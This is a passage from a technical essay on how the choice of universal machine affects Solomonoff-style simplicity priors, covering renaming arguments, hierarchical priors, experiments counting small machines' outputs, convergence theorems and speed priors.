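Let $\sigma$ be any computable rule that renames the possible outputs, giving each string a different new name. Flipping the bits after the tenth is one such rule. If a bit turns $C$ into $D$, then the same bit turns "$C$ followed by $\sigma$" into "$D$ followed by $\sigma$". Replacing every machine with its renamed counterpart therefore leaves the map of which machine leads to which unchanged. If a set of machines contains all the renamed counterparts of its members, a stationary distribution would have to give a machine and its counterpart equal probability, and likewise a string and its new name. But renaming can turn one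 string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings cannot all have the same probability greater than zero, so no such distribution exists.

A smaller set may have a stationary distribution, but then the set of renamed counterparts has one too, with the same probabilities. For instance, if the first set contains $U$ but not its counterpart $W$, the renamed set contains $W$ and gives it the probability that $U$ had. The pattern of emulation therefore gives no reason to prefer either set.

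### How far the renaming argument reaches

Müller concludes much more broadly that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His example is a box of gas. To measure the complexity of its exact state, a physicist first has to write the particles' positions and velocities as a string. Either the positions or the velocities can come first, and the numbers can be written in many formats. Any two encodings that give each state its own string differ only in which string stands for which state, but that difference can change a state's complexity.

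The argument rules out more than the random walk. The number of bits one machine needs to emulate another measures how far apart the two are, but it cannot identify a central machine. Any criterion based only on which machines can emulate which, and in how many bits, must treat $U$ and $W$ alike. Choosing the machine that the others can emulate with the fewest bits, for example, would fail for the same reason.

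Criteria that use other facts about the machines can avoid this problem. If an engineer built $U$ and $W$ from the same set of basic parts, $W$ would need extra parts to count to ten and flip the later bits, so a rule that favoured the machine with fewer parts would choose $U$. Shane Legg's defence of small reference machines, with few states and symbols, depends on a rule of this kind. The difficulty is choosing the set of parts. A part that is basic in one set may be a complicated assembly in another, and there is no obvious way to compare the states of a Turing machine with the symbols of the lambda calculus. This difficulty is serious, but Müller does not prove that it has no solution. Physics might supply a common set of parts, for example, if learners had to build their machines from the same kinds of matter.

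Encodings are not always a free choice either. For example, two cameras of the same model turn a scene into the same string, even though other formats are possible. Müller's theorem is about emulation, and his wider claim seems too strong for the argument behind it, though he presents it as his opinion rather than as a theorem.

### Short translators in both directions

A more modest approach is to choose a reference machine and accept only machines close to it. Marcus Hutter suggested in 2005 that the reference machine should have a short interpreter for any acceptable machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) considers adding the reverse condition, that any acceptable machine should have a short interpreter for the reference machine.

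Hutter's condition rules out $U_{\text{bad}}$, with its million-bit interpreter. The reverse condition rules out a machine that runs ordinary programs only after a million zeros and uses all its shorter programs for something else. Such a machine may be easy to describe, and so easy to emulate, but it makes every ordinary hypothesis up to a million bits longer.

Suppose the limit is $c$ bits in each direction. Two acceptable machines can then emulate each other through the reference machine, using at most $2c$ bits each way and $4c$ in total. By the earlier result on ties, if one hypothesis is simpler than another by more than $4c$ bits on one machine, it must also be simpler on the other machine.

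But any useful limit is large. If the limit is 617 bits, the length of the longer of the two interpreters between combinatory logic and binary lambda calculus, the guarantee starts only at a gap of 2,468 bits. A much lower limit would exclude one of these languages if the other served as the reference and nobody found a shorter interpreter.

The gruesome machine would probably pass as well. An interpreter for $W$ on $U$ is a string $v$ that amounts to "run the rest of the program and flip the output after the tenth bit". If $W$ receives the same string, it runs the rest, flips the later bits and then flips them back, so it produces the output $U$ would have given for the rest alone. So $v$ is also an interpreter for $U$ on $W$, and the translation constants are equal. $v$ would probably take a few hundred bits on a machine as compact as John Tromp's.

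Leike raises a more basic objection, that the test "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine. A learner will accept machines close to the one it starts from, whether that is $U$ or $W$. He also lists interpreter lengths for three universal machines that he designed to make an idealised learning agent behave badly. One of them can run the ordinary machine's programs with no extra bits. For the ordinary machine to run that machine's programs, it needs an interpreter about as long as a description of the ordinary machine together with the axioms of arithmetic, which fit on a few lines. The two-way test would have to be very strict to exclude even a machine designed to cause trouble.

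### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing a machine, a learner could divide its confidence among all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $H(U_i)$ and averages the Solomonoff priors:

$$P_H(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x).$$

He calls the weights a hyperprior, since they are a prior over priors.

Young proves that the average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine. This is not very surprising, because a Solomonoff prior is already a weighted average of every hypothesis that a program can express, and averaging several such priors gives another weighted average of the same hypotheses.

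The converse does more damage. Young proves that every Solomonoff prior, however strange its machine, equals an average over all universal machines with some choice of weights. Call the strange prior $\xi$, and let $c$ be any average over the machines. Since $\xi$ gives some weight to every hypothesis on its list, it gives a little to $c$. Remove a small part of that weight, $\delta$, and scale up what remains. The result, $\xi'$, is still a Solomonoff prior, so it belongs to one of the machines in the average. Then

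$$\xi = (1 - \delta)\,\xi' + \delta\,c.$$

The right-hand side equals $\xi$ exactly, even though it gives every universal machine some weight. So even the prior of $U_{\text{bad}}$ is an average over all universal machines. Young accepts that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

Two machines are enough to show what averaging does to a tie. Suppose $U$ makes a hundred zeros 1,024 times as probable as ten zeros and ninety ones. $W$ then has exactly the opposite preference. With equal weights on $U$ and $W$, the average gives the two strings the same probability, so the learner no longer has a preference at all. With weights of 90% and 10%, the odds are

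$$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}024 + 0.1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1{,}024} \approx 8.9 \text{ to } 1,$$

or almost exactly the odds the learner gave the machines. Equal weights for all machines would not be an option in any case, since there are infinitely many of them.

What the hyperprior adds is a way to learn from experience. Young wanted an idealised model of training on a dataset, which he thinks Solomonoff's method cannot provide because it predicts one sequence at a time. After a dataset $X$ of separate sequences, each machine's weight becomes proportional to

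$$H(U_i)\prod_{x \in X} P_{U_i}(x).$$

Machines that assigned the dataset high probability gain weight. The new average is again the Solomonoff prior of some machine, so the learner has in effect replaced its reference machine with one that better fits the data it has seen.

If the learner with equal weights on $U$ and $W$ sees one complete sequence of a hundred zeros, the odds between the machines become 1,024 to 1 in favour of $U$. If a new sequence then begins with ten zeros, the learner prefers ninety more zeros to ninety ones by 512 to 1. After two complete sequences of zeros, this preference rises to about 1,023 to 1, nearly as high as if the learner had used $U$ from the beginning. A second learner that started with different weights would soon reach similar odds, provided it gave $U$ some weight. More generally, Young shows that the total extra error on the dataset, compared with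 the true source of the sequences, is less than $-\log_2 H(U_\mu)$ bits, where $U_\mu$ is a machine that generates them. This limit does not grow with the dataset, so the average extra error per sequence shrinks towards zero.

This is probably the most promising of the proposals for learners that share a world. Their experience of other sequences gives them a reason to agree about an unfamiliar one, and no one has to declare a machine natural. But the proposal assumes that the order of the sequences makes no difference and that the new one comes from the same source as the old. These assumptions exclude one kind of grue from the start, a rule such as "zeros until today, ones from tomorrow". They may well be reasonable, but the exclusion doesn't depend on simplicity.

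Shared experience also cannot favour one machine over another if both give it the same probability. Suppose $W'$ differs from $U$ only in flipping the later bits of outputs that begin with ten zeros. If no sequence in the dataset begins that way, $U$ and $W'$ give the dataset the same probability, so it does not change the odds between them. Two learners with the same experience but different hyperpriors may then disagree completely about the first sequence that does begin with ten zeros. Young also lists as a limitation that his method considers programs only by their outputs, so it cannot break an exact tie between two hypotheses that differ only in ontology.

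Bauwens and colleagues briefly suggest a related, practical approach: using large language models as a source of shared probabilities, because these models learn from a huge amount of data from people and nature. They add that people would still have to agree on the model and its training data.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Fernando Soler-Toscano and colleagues have approached the question experimentally. Like Marvin Minsky and Daniel Bobrow, they run very small machines, but on a far larger scale, and they count how often each string appears. By a theorem of Leonid Levin's, a string's complexity equals $-\log_2$ of its algorithmic probability, up to a constant, so strings that many machines produce should be simple. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) argues that this method involves fewer arbitrary choices,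 because it requires fixing only a standard model of computation, not a particular universal machine.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, covered all the machines with five states and two symbols. A two-symbol machine with $n$ states has $2n$ instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction has $4n + 2$ possible forms, of which $4n$ write a symbol, move left or right and enter a state, and two write a symbol and halt. There are therefore $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines, or about 11 billion with four states and 26.6 trillion with five.

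The researchers used symmetries so that they had to generate only 4/11 of the five-state machines, which still took 25 processors 18 days. They stopped each machine after 500 steps. Some five-state machines run for millions of steps before halting, but these seem to be extremely rare. In a sample of 12.3 billion machines, only 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. The full count produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits.

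The 128 seven-bit strings fell into 31 groups of equal frequency. The table gives the positions of some of them, with 1 for the most frequent group.

| String | Group |
|---|---|
| 0000000 | 1 |
| 0000001 | 2 |
| 0101010 | 3 |
| 0000011 | 7 |
| 0100101 | 8 |
| 0001111 | 23 |
| 0010111 | 31 |

Nobody designed these machines to favour particular strings, but they produce unbroken zeros more often than zeros followed by ones. In this small way, their output fits a preference for "green" over "grue". But they also produce 0100101 more often than 0001111, although most people would probably find the second string easier to describe, as "three zeros, then four ones".

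Soler-Toscano and colleagues also compared the five-state machines with the four-state machines, which produce 1,832 strings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93. This agreement is strong, but it is limited evidence of a natural measure because the two classes use the same kind of machine, and every four-state machine is also a five-state machine with one state that it never enters. Short strings are also generally more frequent than long ones in both classes, which raises the correlation regardless of how the classes rank strings of the same length.

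Two rankings can also be highly correlated and still order many particular pairs differently. If two measurements follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with a rank correlation of 0.93, they put about one pair in nine in opposite orders. The figure for these machines may be quite different, since the largest disagreements involve strings that the four-state machines rank equally. But the two classes do reverse some pairs. For example, they disagree about which of 000100 and 101001 is more frequent. To break a tie, a learner needs the order of one particular pair, and a correlation over 1,832 strings does little to establish it.

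Comparisons between different kinds of machine are more relevant but much smaller. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compared small Turing machines with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours. It reports a strong correlation "in spite of certain crossings", and illustrates it with strings of four bits. There are only 16 such strings, or six if one ignores reversal and the swapping of 0 and 1. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar comparison using all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols.

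Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, added tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and attach others to the end. They sampled 2,000 machines of each kind, from 2,985,984 three-state Turing machines, 65,536 cellular automata and 50,625 tag systems. The Turing machines and cellular automata ran for 100 steps. They then cut the outputs into pieces of four to seven bits, ranked the pieces by frequency and found correlations between the rankings. They also found correlations with photographs, human genes and the files on a hard disk, and took this as evidence that the world works like a computation. Some of the correlation may arise simply because neighbouring bits tend to match. In any source where they do, 0000 and 1111 will be among the most common pieces, whether or not short programs produced them.

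The experiments suggest that simple formalisms which nobody has tampered with agree roughly about very short strings, and much better than the translation constants guarantee. This is some evidence against the fear that every choice of machine is as good as any other. But one still has to choose a formalism. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* leaves open how much the rankings would change with, for instance, a tape that extends in only one direction. The experiments also do not cover machines with large libraries of ready-made functions, which are arguably a better model of an experienced learner.

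The strings are also far shorter than most hypotheses. The five-state count is complete only up to 11 bits, and even Tromp's program for the primes takes 167. According to *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026), the five-state machines are still the most notable class covered in full, and work on six states requires sampling or a partial count. There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines as five-state ones, so complete counts are unlikely to reach strings long enough to state two rival theories.

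## What more data settles between two simplicity priors

If no reference machine is the natural one, two learners can start with different simplicity priors without either being mistaken. The usual reassurance is that the difference will disappear as data accumulate, and a theorem from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction supports this for an ideal learner that only watches and predicts. The theorem gives much less support for learners that must compute their predictions or choose their own actions, and none in an exact tie.

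### From random programs to predictions

The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with $x$ when a fair coin toss determines each bit of its program. The machine reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time, and it never erases anything.

Rathmanner and Hutter calculate it by counting programs. Suppose all programs of exactly 100 bits are equally probable, and the machine has already written $x$ after reading a certain 20 bits. The other 80 bits cannot undo this, so all $2^{80}$ of the 100-bit programs that begin with those 20 bits produce $x$. Their combined probability is $2^{80} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-20}$. The 100 has dropped out, and the short program counts for $2^{-20}$ whatever length one starts with. Adding up all such programs gives

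$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p$ ranges over the minimal programs for $x$, those that make $U$ write $x$ but would not if their last bit were missing. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

$$M_U(1 \mid x) = \frac{M_U(x1)}{M_U(x)}.$$

For example, suppose only two minimal programs write ten zeros. One has 20 bits and writes another zero next, and the other has 22 bits and writes a one. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the learner gives another zero a probability of 80%. (A real machine has infinitely many such programs. Some never write another bit, so Neth rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to one.)

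One can also write the prior as an average over processes instead of programs, with more weight on simpler processes. Each process that a program can simulate, including random ones such as a biased coin, assigns a probability to $x$. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two versions differ by at most a constant factor.

### The limit on total error

Suppose the shortest program that generates the whole infinite sequence of data has $K$ bits. That program produces every beginning of the sequence, so $M_U$ of the data so far never falls below $2^{-K}$. Suppose also that the learner always guesses the bit it considers more probable. Whenever it guesses wrong, the bit that appeared had a probability of at most one half, so $M_U$ of the data falls by at least half. More than $K$ wrong guesses would push $M_U$ below $2^{-K}$, so the learner makes at most $K$, however long the sequence.

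A slightly finer calculation adds up the probability that the learner fails to give to the correct bit at each step:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M_U(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})\bigr) \le K \ln 2.$$

For a sequence with a 167-bit program, like John Tromp's for the primes, the learner makes at most 167 wrong guesses, and the sum is at most about 116. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach certainty.

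Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for random processes. If a computable process $\mu$ generates the data, the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones have an expected total of at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. This holds for any computable process, but the learner may need a long time to learn a complicated one.

The limit on total errors is often too pessimistic. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits, for which the limit allows roughly a million errors. But once the learner has seen the image, it needs only the instruction "copy that again". A second theorem, which measures complexity given the past data, allows very few errors from then on.

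### Why two priors come to predict alike

Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a translation constant. If a second machine needs 617 extra bits to run the 167-bit program, the upper bound on its learner's wrong guesses rises from 167 to 784. Both bounds are finite, so both learners eventually predict the sequence correctly and therefore agree.

Neth gives a more general argument. If $U$ has an $a$-bit interpreter for $V$, then $M_U(x)$ is at least $2^{-a}$ times $M_V(x)$ for every string $x$, and a similar inequality holds in the other direction. So neither learner rules out anything the other considers possible. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such learners, given the same data, almost surely come to agree about every future event, not just the next bit. "Almost surely" means that each learner gives the exceptions probability zero.

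According to Sterkenburg, every pair of Solomonoff priors has exceptions, sequences on which their predictions never converge. No program generates any of these sequences, because learners using either prior succeed on every sequence that a program can generate. This is about as strong a guarantee as possible for a learner that only observes a computable world.

### What the machine decides in the meantime

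The theorem limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. A learner using the machine that flips every bit after the tenth, a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue", expects a one after seeing ten zeros. If a zero appears instead, the learner drops its favourite hypothesis and soon recovers. If an endless run of zeros takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine and 30 on this one, the flipping raises the limit from 20 wrong guesses to 30.

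That is a small loss over a lifetime, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to act on the eleventh bit. One could also build the machine to flip the bits after the thousandth or the billionth, so no fixed amount of data is enough to prevent this.

Sterkenburg traces the confusion to the order in which the machines and the data are fixed. If two machines are fixed first, their predictions almost surely converge as the data grow. But real learners always have a fixed amount of data, and if the machines are chosen after the data are fixed, the ratio between the probabilities they give those data "can be literally anything".

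Ordinary machines also have small preferences of this kind. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after $n$ ones in a row, the probability of a zero is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, so it rises slightly whenever $n$ is a simple number. Both probabilities are tiny, but a zero is more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because a shorter program can output 1,000,000. A machine with a very short program for 982,093 would reverse this difference.

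### Neth's dilemma

No algorithm can calculate the Solomonoff prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Defenders usually answer that a computer can approximate the prior, for instance by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this answer undermines another of their defences, that the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run.

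His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a computable predictor $p$ always gives 0 and 1 probabilities that add up to one. Because $p$ is computable, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which $p$ gives the lower probability (or 0 if they are equal). The predictor never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above one half, so it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Every such predictor therefore gives some computable infinite sequence a probability of zero.

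Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that if one learner gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the first learner must also give positive probability to the two moving towards total disagreement on the same evidence.

This can happen with two deliberately crude learners. The first is certain that the data come from a fair coin. The second initially considers a fair coin and an endless run of zeros equally likely. After ten zeros, the second learner favours the endless run by 1,024 to 1, while the first still thinks the next digit is equally likely to be a zero or a one. As the zeros continue, the second becomes practically certain that they will never stop, but the first still gives that a probability of zero.

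So a defender of Solomonoff's method can have guaranteed convergence with a predictor that nobody can use, or a usable predictor without the guarantee. Neth considers two responses. One is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. This restores convergence, but the learners then share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable, which Solomonoff's method was supposed to make unnecessary. The other is to say that the learner's real probabilities are the ideal ones and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical learner can have an uncomputable prior in any useful sense.

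A third way out is to let the approximation improve for ever. Sterkenburg answers that a learner has to stop calculating before it can predict. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it too. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of machine, so advising learners to approximate Solomonoff's predictor excludes almost nothing.

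The dilemma is probably less damaging in practice than in principle, because Putnam's sequences are likely to be rare. Generating one requires running the learner's own program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent with a copy of the learner could do that, but natural processes such as the weather presumably don't work that way. And if two computable learners both give some weight to the process that generates their data, both converge on its probabilities, whatever else they rule out. But this isn't guaranteed to happen in every computable world.

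### Learners that choose their own data

The learners so far have only observed data. A learner that acts also affects which data it gets, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the data that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

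Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour. Choose a computable rule $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent obeys $\pi$, but gives zero reward for ever after the first disobedience. Leike and Hutter call that outcome hell. The new prior is

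$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give everything it sees the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent considers hell ($\nu$) 100 times as probable as $\xi$. It expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099, from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

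This tie is provisional because pulling the right lever once could refute $\nu$, but the agent never pulls it. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a rule that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the machine that defines this prior can run an ordinary machine's programs with about seven extra bits, so it need not be very different from an ordinary machine.

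Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has two possible actions. The machine that defines this prior reads $m$ random bits before the rest of the program, and whenever one of these bits is 1, it swaps the two actions at the corresponding step. Since every pattern of swaps is equally probable, the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every way of behaving is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits and an agent with a longer life needs a different machine.

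An agent with either prior can still learn about what it does. Leike proves that if an agent's predictions converge along its own course of action, its estimates of the resulting rewards converge too. The dogmatic agent knows exactly what reward the left lever gives. But two agents with different dogmas can disagree for ever about the levers they don't pull, even if each is right about its own.

More exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, designed by Tor Lattimore, that makes extra experiments and whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that are, by its own estimate, very probably disastrous. "Best possible" also means only the best from wherever the agent has ended up, which may be a trap it cannot leave. Exploration is much safer in worlds where no mistake is permanent.

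### Exact ties

Even an ideal learner that tries everything cannot change its odds between exactly tied hypotheses, such as "double the position" and "start at 2 and keep adding 2".

Solomonoff's formula hides any disagreement about them. Suppose the doubling program takes 40 bits on machine $U$ and the adding program 43. Together they contribute

$$2^{-40} + 2^{-43}$$

to the probability of the even numbers. Suppose that on $V$ the lengths are the other way round and all other programs are the same. The contribution is still $2^{-43} + 2^{-40}$. Two learners using these machines make identical predictions from the first bit onwards, yet one favours doubling by 8 to 1 and the other favours adding by 8 to 1. A billion more even numbers would change neither figure.

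The formula gives the same result for both machines because it depends only on which program produces which output, and every program produces the same output on both. The machines differ in how they carry out the programs, which the formula does not include. In the version that averages over processes, doubling and adding count as a single process, so the disagreement does not appear at all.

The complexity of the data is 40 bits on each machine whichever rule produced the numbers, so it cannot distinguish the rules either. Only the lengths of the two programs, 40 and 43 bits, can distinguish them.

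Even then, the answer can depend on how the learner groups its programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines the weight of a hypothesis as the chance that random code expresses it, so a hypothesis gains weight if it can be written in many ways, as it may be when the choice of coordinates is free. For example, the hypothesis that Newton's universe is at rest still has about a billion times the weight of any one velocity specified in 30 bits. But there are about a billion such velocities, so "at rest" has roughly the same weight as "moving at some velocity".

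### Whether convergence justifies Occam's razor

Solomonoff's theorem shows that his predictors, which favour simplicity, converge on the truth in any computable world. Some writers conclude that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, but Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the convergence does not depend on that preference.

He uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which says that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian averages over all "effective" processes, with effective weights. (Effective means, roughly, that a program can approximate the probabilities from below.) But any Bayesian average over a countable list of processes has a limit on its total error. If the true process has weight $W$, the limit is

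$$-\log_2 W \text{ bits}.$$

A weight of one in a thousand gives about ten bits, whether the process is simple or complicated. If the weights of the million simplest processes were reversed, so that the most complicated of them had the most weight, the learner would still converge, because the proof requires only that the true process has some weight. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's predictors succeed in effective worlds because the assumption that the world is effective is built into them.

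*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) holds instead that the preference for simple models is crucial to the convergence proofs, which work because they measure each hypothesis by the length of its code. This is partly right, because the weights on an infinite list can add up to one only if they eventually shrink towards zero, so every learner must disfavour most of the hypotheses far down its list. But any set of weights corresponds to some code, with shorter codewords for the hypotheses that have more weight. In that sense every prior is a simplicity prior, including the reversed one, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the hypotheses people call simple.

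Another answer is to derive the preference for simplicity instead of assuming it. Rathmanner and Hutter start by treating all programs of a given length as equally probable, find that short programs end up with more weight, and take this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly begins with a world generated by a random program. The derivation is correct, but "random program" means random on a particular machine, and on the bit-flipping machine the same reasoning favours a break after the tenth zero. Assuming that a random program generates the world is also much stronger than assuming that some program does. In a later chapter, Sterkenburg points out that one can define the same class of predictors with biased coins instead of fair ones, and that the simple link between probability and length then disappears.

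Sterkenburg suggested in 2016 that it might be more plausible to assume that predictors must be effective than that the world must be. If people can only use effective methods, a predictor that eventually does as well as any such method is the best available. By 2026 he doubted this too, because the predictions of Solomonoff's predictors are not effective in the required sense. He also thinks the advice to aim for universality amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, which is not Occam's razor.

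The most practical defence of simplicity priors is that learners using them learn simple worlds quickly, and the world seems fairly simple. Rathmanner and Hutter mention that image compressors that use repeated structure at different scales work especially well on natural scenery, and that numbers with low complexity are more common on the internet. The world's apparent simplicity is a good reason to expect 22 after the first ten even numbers. But we infer that simplicity from experience, so it cannot justify learning from experience in the first place. It also gives no reason to prefer doubling to adding, since the two rules are equally successful in every possible world.

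## Measures of simplicity that rank the same rivals differently

Two learners that use the same reference machine assign every program the same length, but they can still rank two hypotheses differently, because one may measure simplicity by program length and the other by running time. Statisticians often count a model's adjustable parameters, and philosophers often count the kinds of thing a theory requires. These measures often rank hypotheses the same way, but when they don't, none is obviously the right one for breaking a tie.

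### Short programs and fast programs

Leonid Levin combined length and time in one number. If a program $p$ takes $t(p,x)$ steps to output $x$, its cost is its length plus the base-two logarithm of the number of steps. The time-penalised complexity of $x$ is the lowest cost of any program that outputs it:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program.

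In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this idea, the speed prior. In *The New AI* he starts from the postulate that all the strings no method can compute within time $t$ have a total probability at most proportional to $1/t$. The prior itself uses an algorithm called FAST, which runs in phases. In phase $i$, every program of up to $i$ bits gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Then

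$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the inner sum covers the programs that output $x$ in phase $i$.

A program first succeeds in the phase that matches its value on Levin's measure, which combines length and running time. The factor $2^{-i}$ therefore already penalises length, and the factor $2^{-|p|}$ penalises it again. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that each program contributes $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant that penalises length only once, in which each program contributes $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$.

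Two different programs can print the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One is recursive and contains little more than that definition. To find the tenth number, it works out the ninth and the eighth separately, and it finds each of those the same way, so it repeats most of its work many times. The other runs a loop that stores the last two numbers and adds them. Both programs print the same sequence for ever, so they are exactly tied.

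Suppose the recursive program takes 100 bits and the loop takes 120. To print the first 55 numbers, the recursive program calls itself about $2^{40}$ times (over a trillion), while the loop needs about $2^6$ additions. If each call or addition is one step, the three measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Recursion | Loop | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 | 120 | 1,048,576 to 1 for recursion |
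| Length plus log of time | 140 | 126 | 16,384 to 1 for the loop |
| Twice length plus log of time | 240 | 246 | 64 to 1 for recursion |

The loop ranks above the recursive program on the second measure but below it again on Schmidhuber's original one, where the loop's 20 extra bits count as 40. So even two learners that both penalise slow programs can choose different ones.

The ranking also depends on how much of the sequence the programs have printed. After ten numbers, the recursive program has made about 450 calls and leads on all three measures. The loop overtakes it on the second measure at the 34th number, and on the third by the 75th, when the recursive program needs about $2^{54}$ calls.

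Unlike an ordinary prior, a speed prior can therefore shift the odds between exactly tied hypotheses as data accumulate. It keeps penalising a program for the time it has used, even if all its predictions are correct. Filan and colleagues prove that under their variant the contribution of much slower programs tends to zero. Two learners with the same speed prior would both come to favour the loop, but only because it runs faster, not because they had learned anything new about where the numbers come from.

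Penalising time also weakens the guarantee on prediction. Filan and colleagues prove a limit on their variant's errors that, unlike Solomonoff's, grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length and covers only sequences that a program can generate reasonably quickly.

### Adjustable parameters and the Occam factor

A model with adjustable parameters can fit many different data sets, and Bayesian statistics penalises it for this without any special rule. To find the probability that a model $H$ gives the data $D$, one averages over the possible values of its parameters $w$:

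$$P(D \mid H) = \int P(D \mid w, H)\,P(w \mid H)\,dw.$$

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, treats a model's marginal likelihood as the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters multiplied by an Occam factor. The Occam factor is roughly the fraction of the parameters' original range that remains plausible after seeing the data.

Take ten tosses of a coin that give five heads. A model in which the coin is fair gives this particular sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A more flexible model has one parameter, the chance of heads, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Its best setting is one half, where it fits exactly as well as the fair-coin model. But the average over all settings is

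$$\int_0^1 w^5(1-w)^5\,dw = \frac{5!\,5!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2{,}772}.$$

The Occam factor is therefore 1,024/2,772, or about 0.37, and the data favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. If nine of the ten tosses had been heads, the flexible model would have given the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the data would have favoured that model by about 9 to 1.

The penalty arises because the probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to one. A flexible model spreads this probability over many data sets, so each gets less. MacKay illustrated this with a well-known sketch, and Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, calculated the actual curves for a toy problem. A parameter that the data hardly constrain adds very little to the penalty, so the penalty is not simply a count of parameters. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact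 form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, call the kind of complexity being penalised "flexibility".

The Occam factor cannot break a tie, because it is already part of $P(D \mid H)$, and tied hypotheses have the same $P(D \mid H)$ by definition. For example, George Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. Any particular sequence with five reds and five blacks has probability 1/2,772, the same as for the coin of unknown bias, and the probabilities also match for every other sequence.

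The coin has a fixed hidden property, and its tosses are independent given that property. The urn has no adjustable parameter, but its contents change after every draw, so each draw affects the next. The two hypotheses are exactly tied even after the coin's Occam penalty is included. A person who counts parameters will prefer the urn, while someone who prefers fixed properties to changing ones will choose the coin.

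### Many worlds and Bohm's particles

The best-known case in physics concerns rival accounts of quantum mechanics, which describes a system of particles by a wave function, $\psi$. The wave function assigns a number to each possible arrangement of the particles and changes according to the Schrödinger equation. If an electron may go left or right, the equation implies that after a measurement one part of the wave function describes an instrument reading "left" and another part describes an instrument reading "right", but experimenters only ever see one reading.

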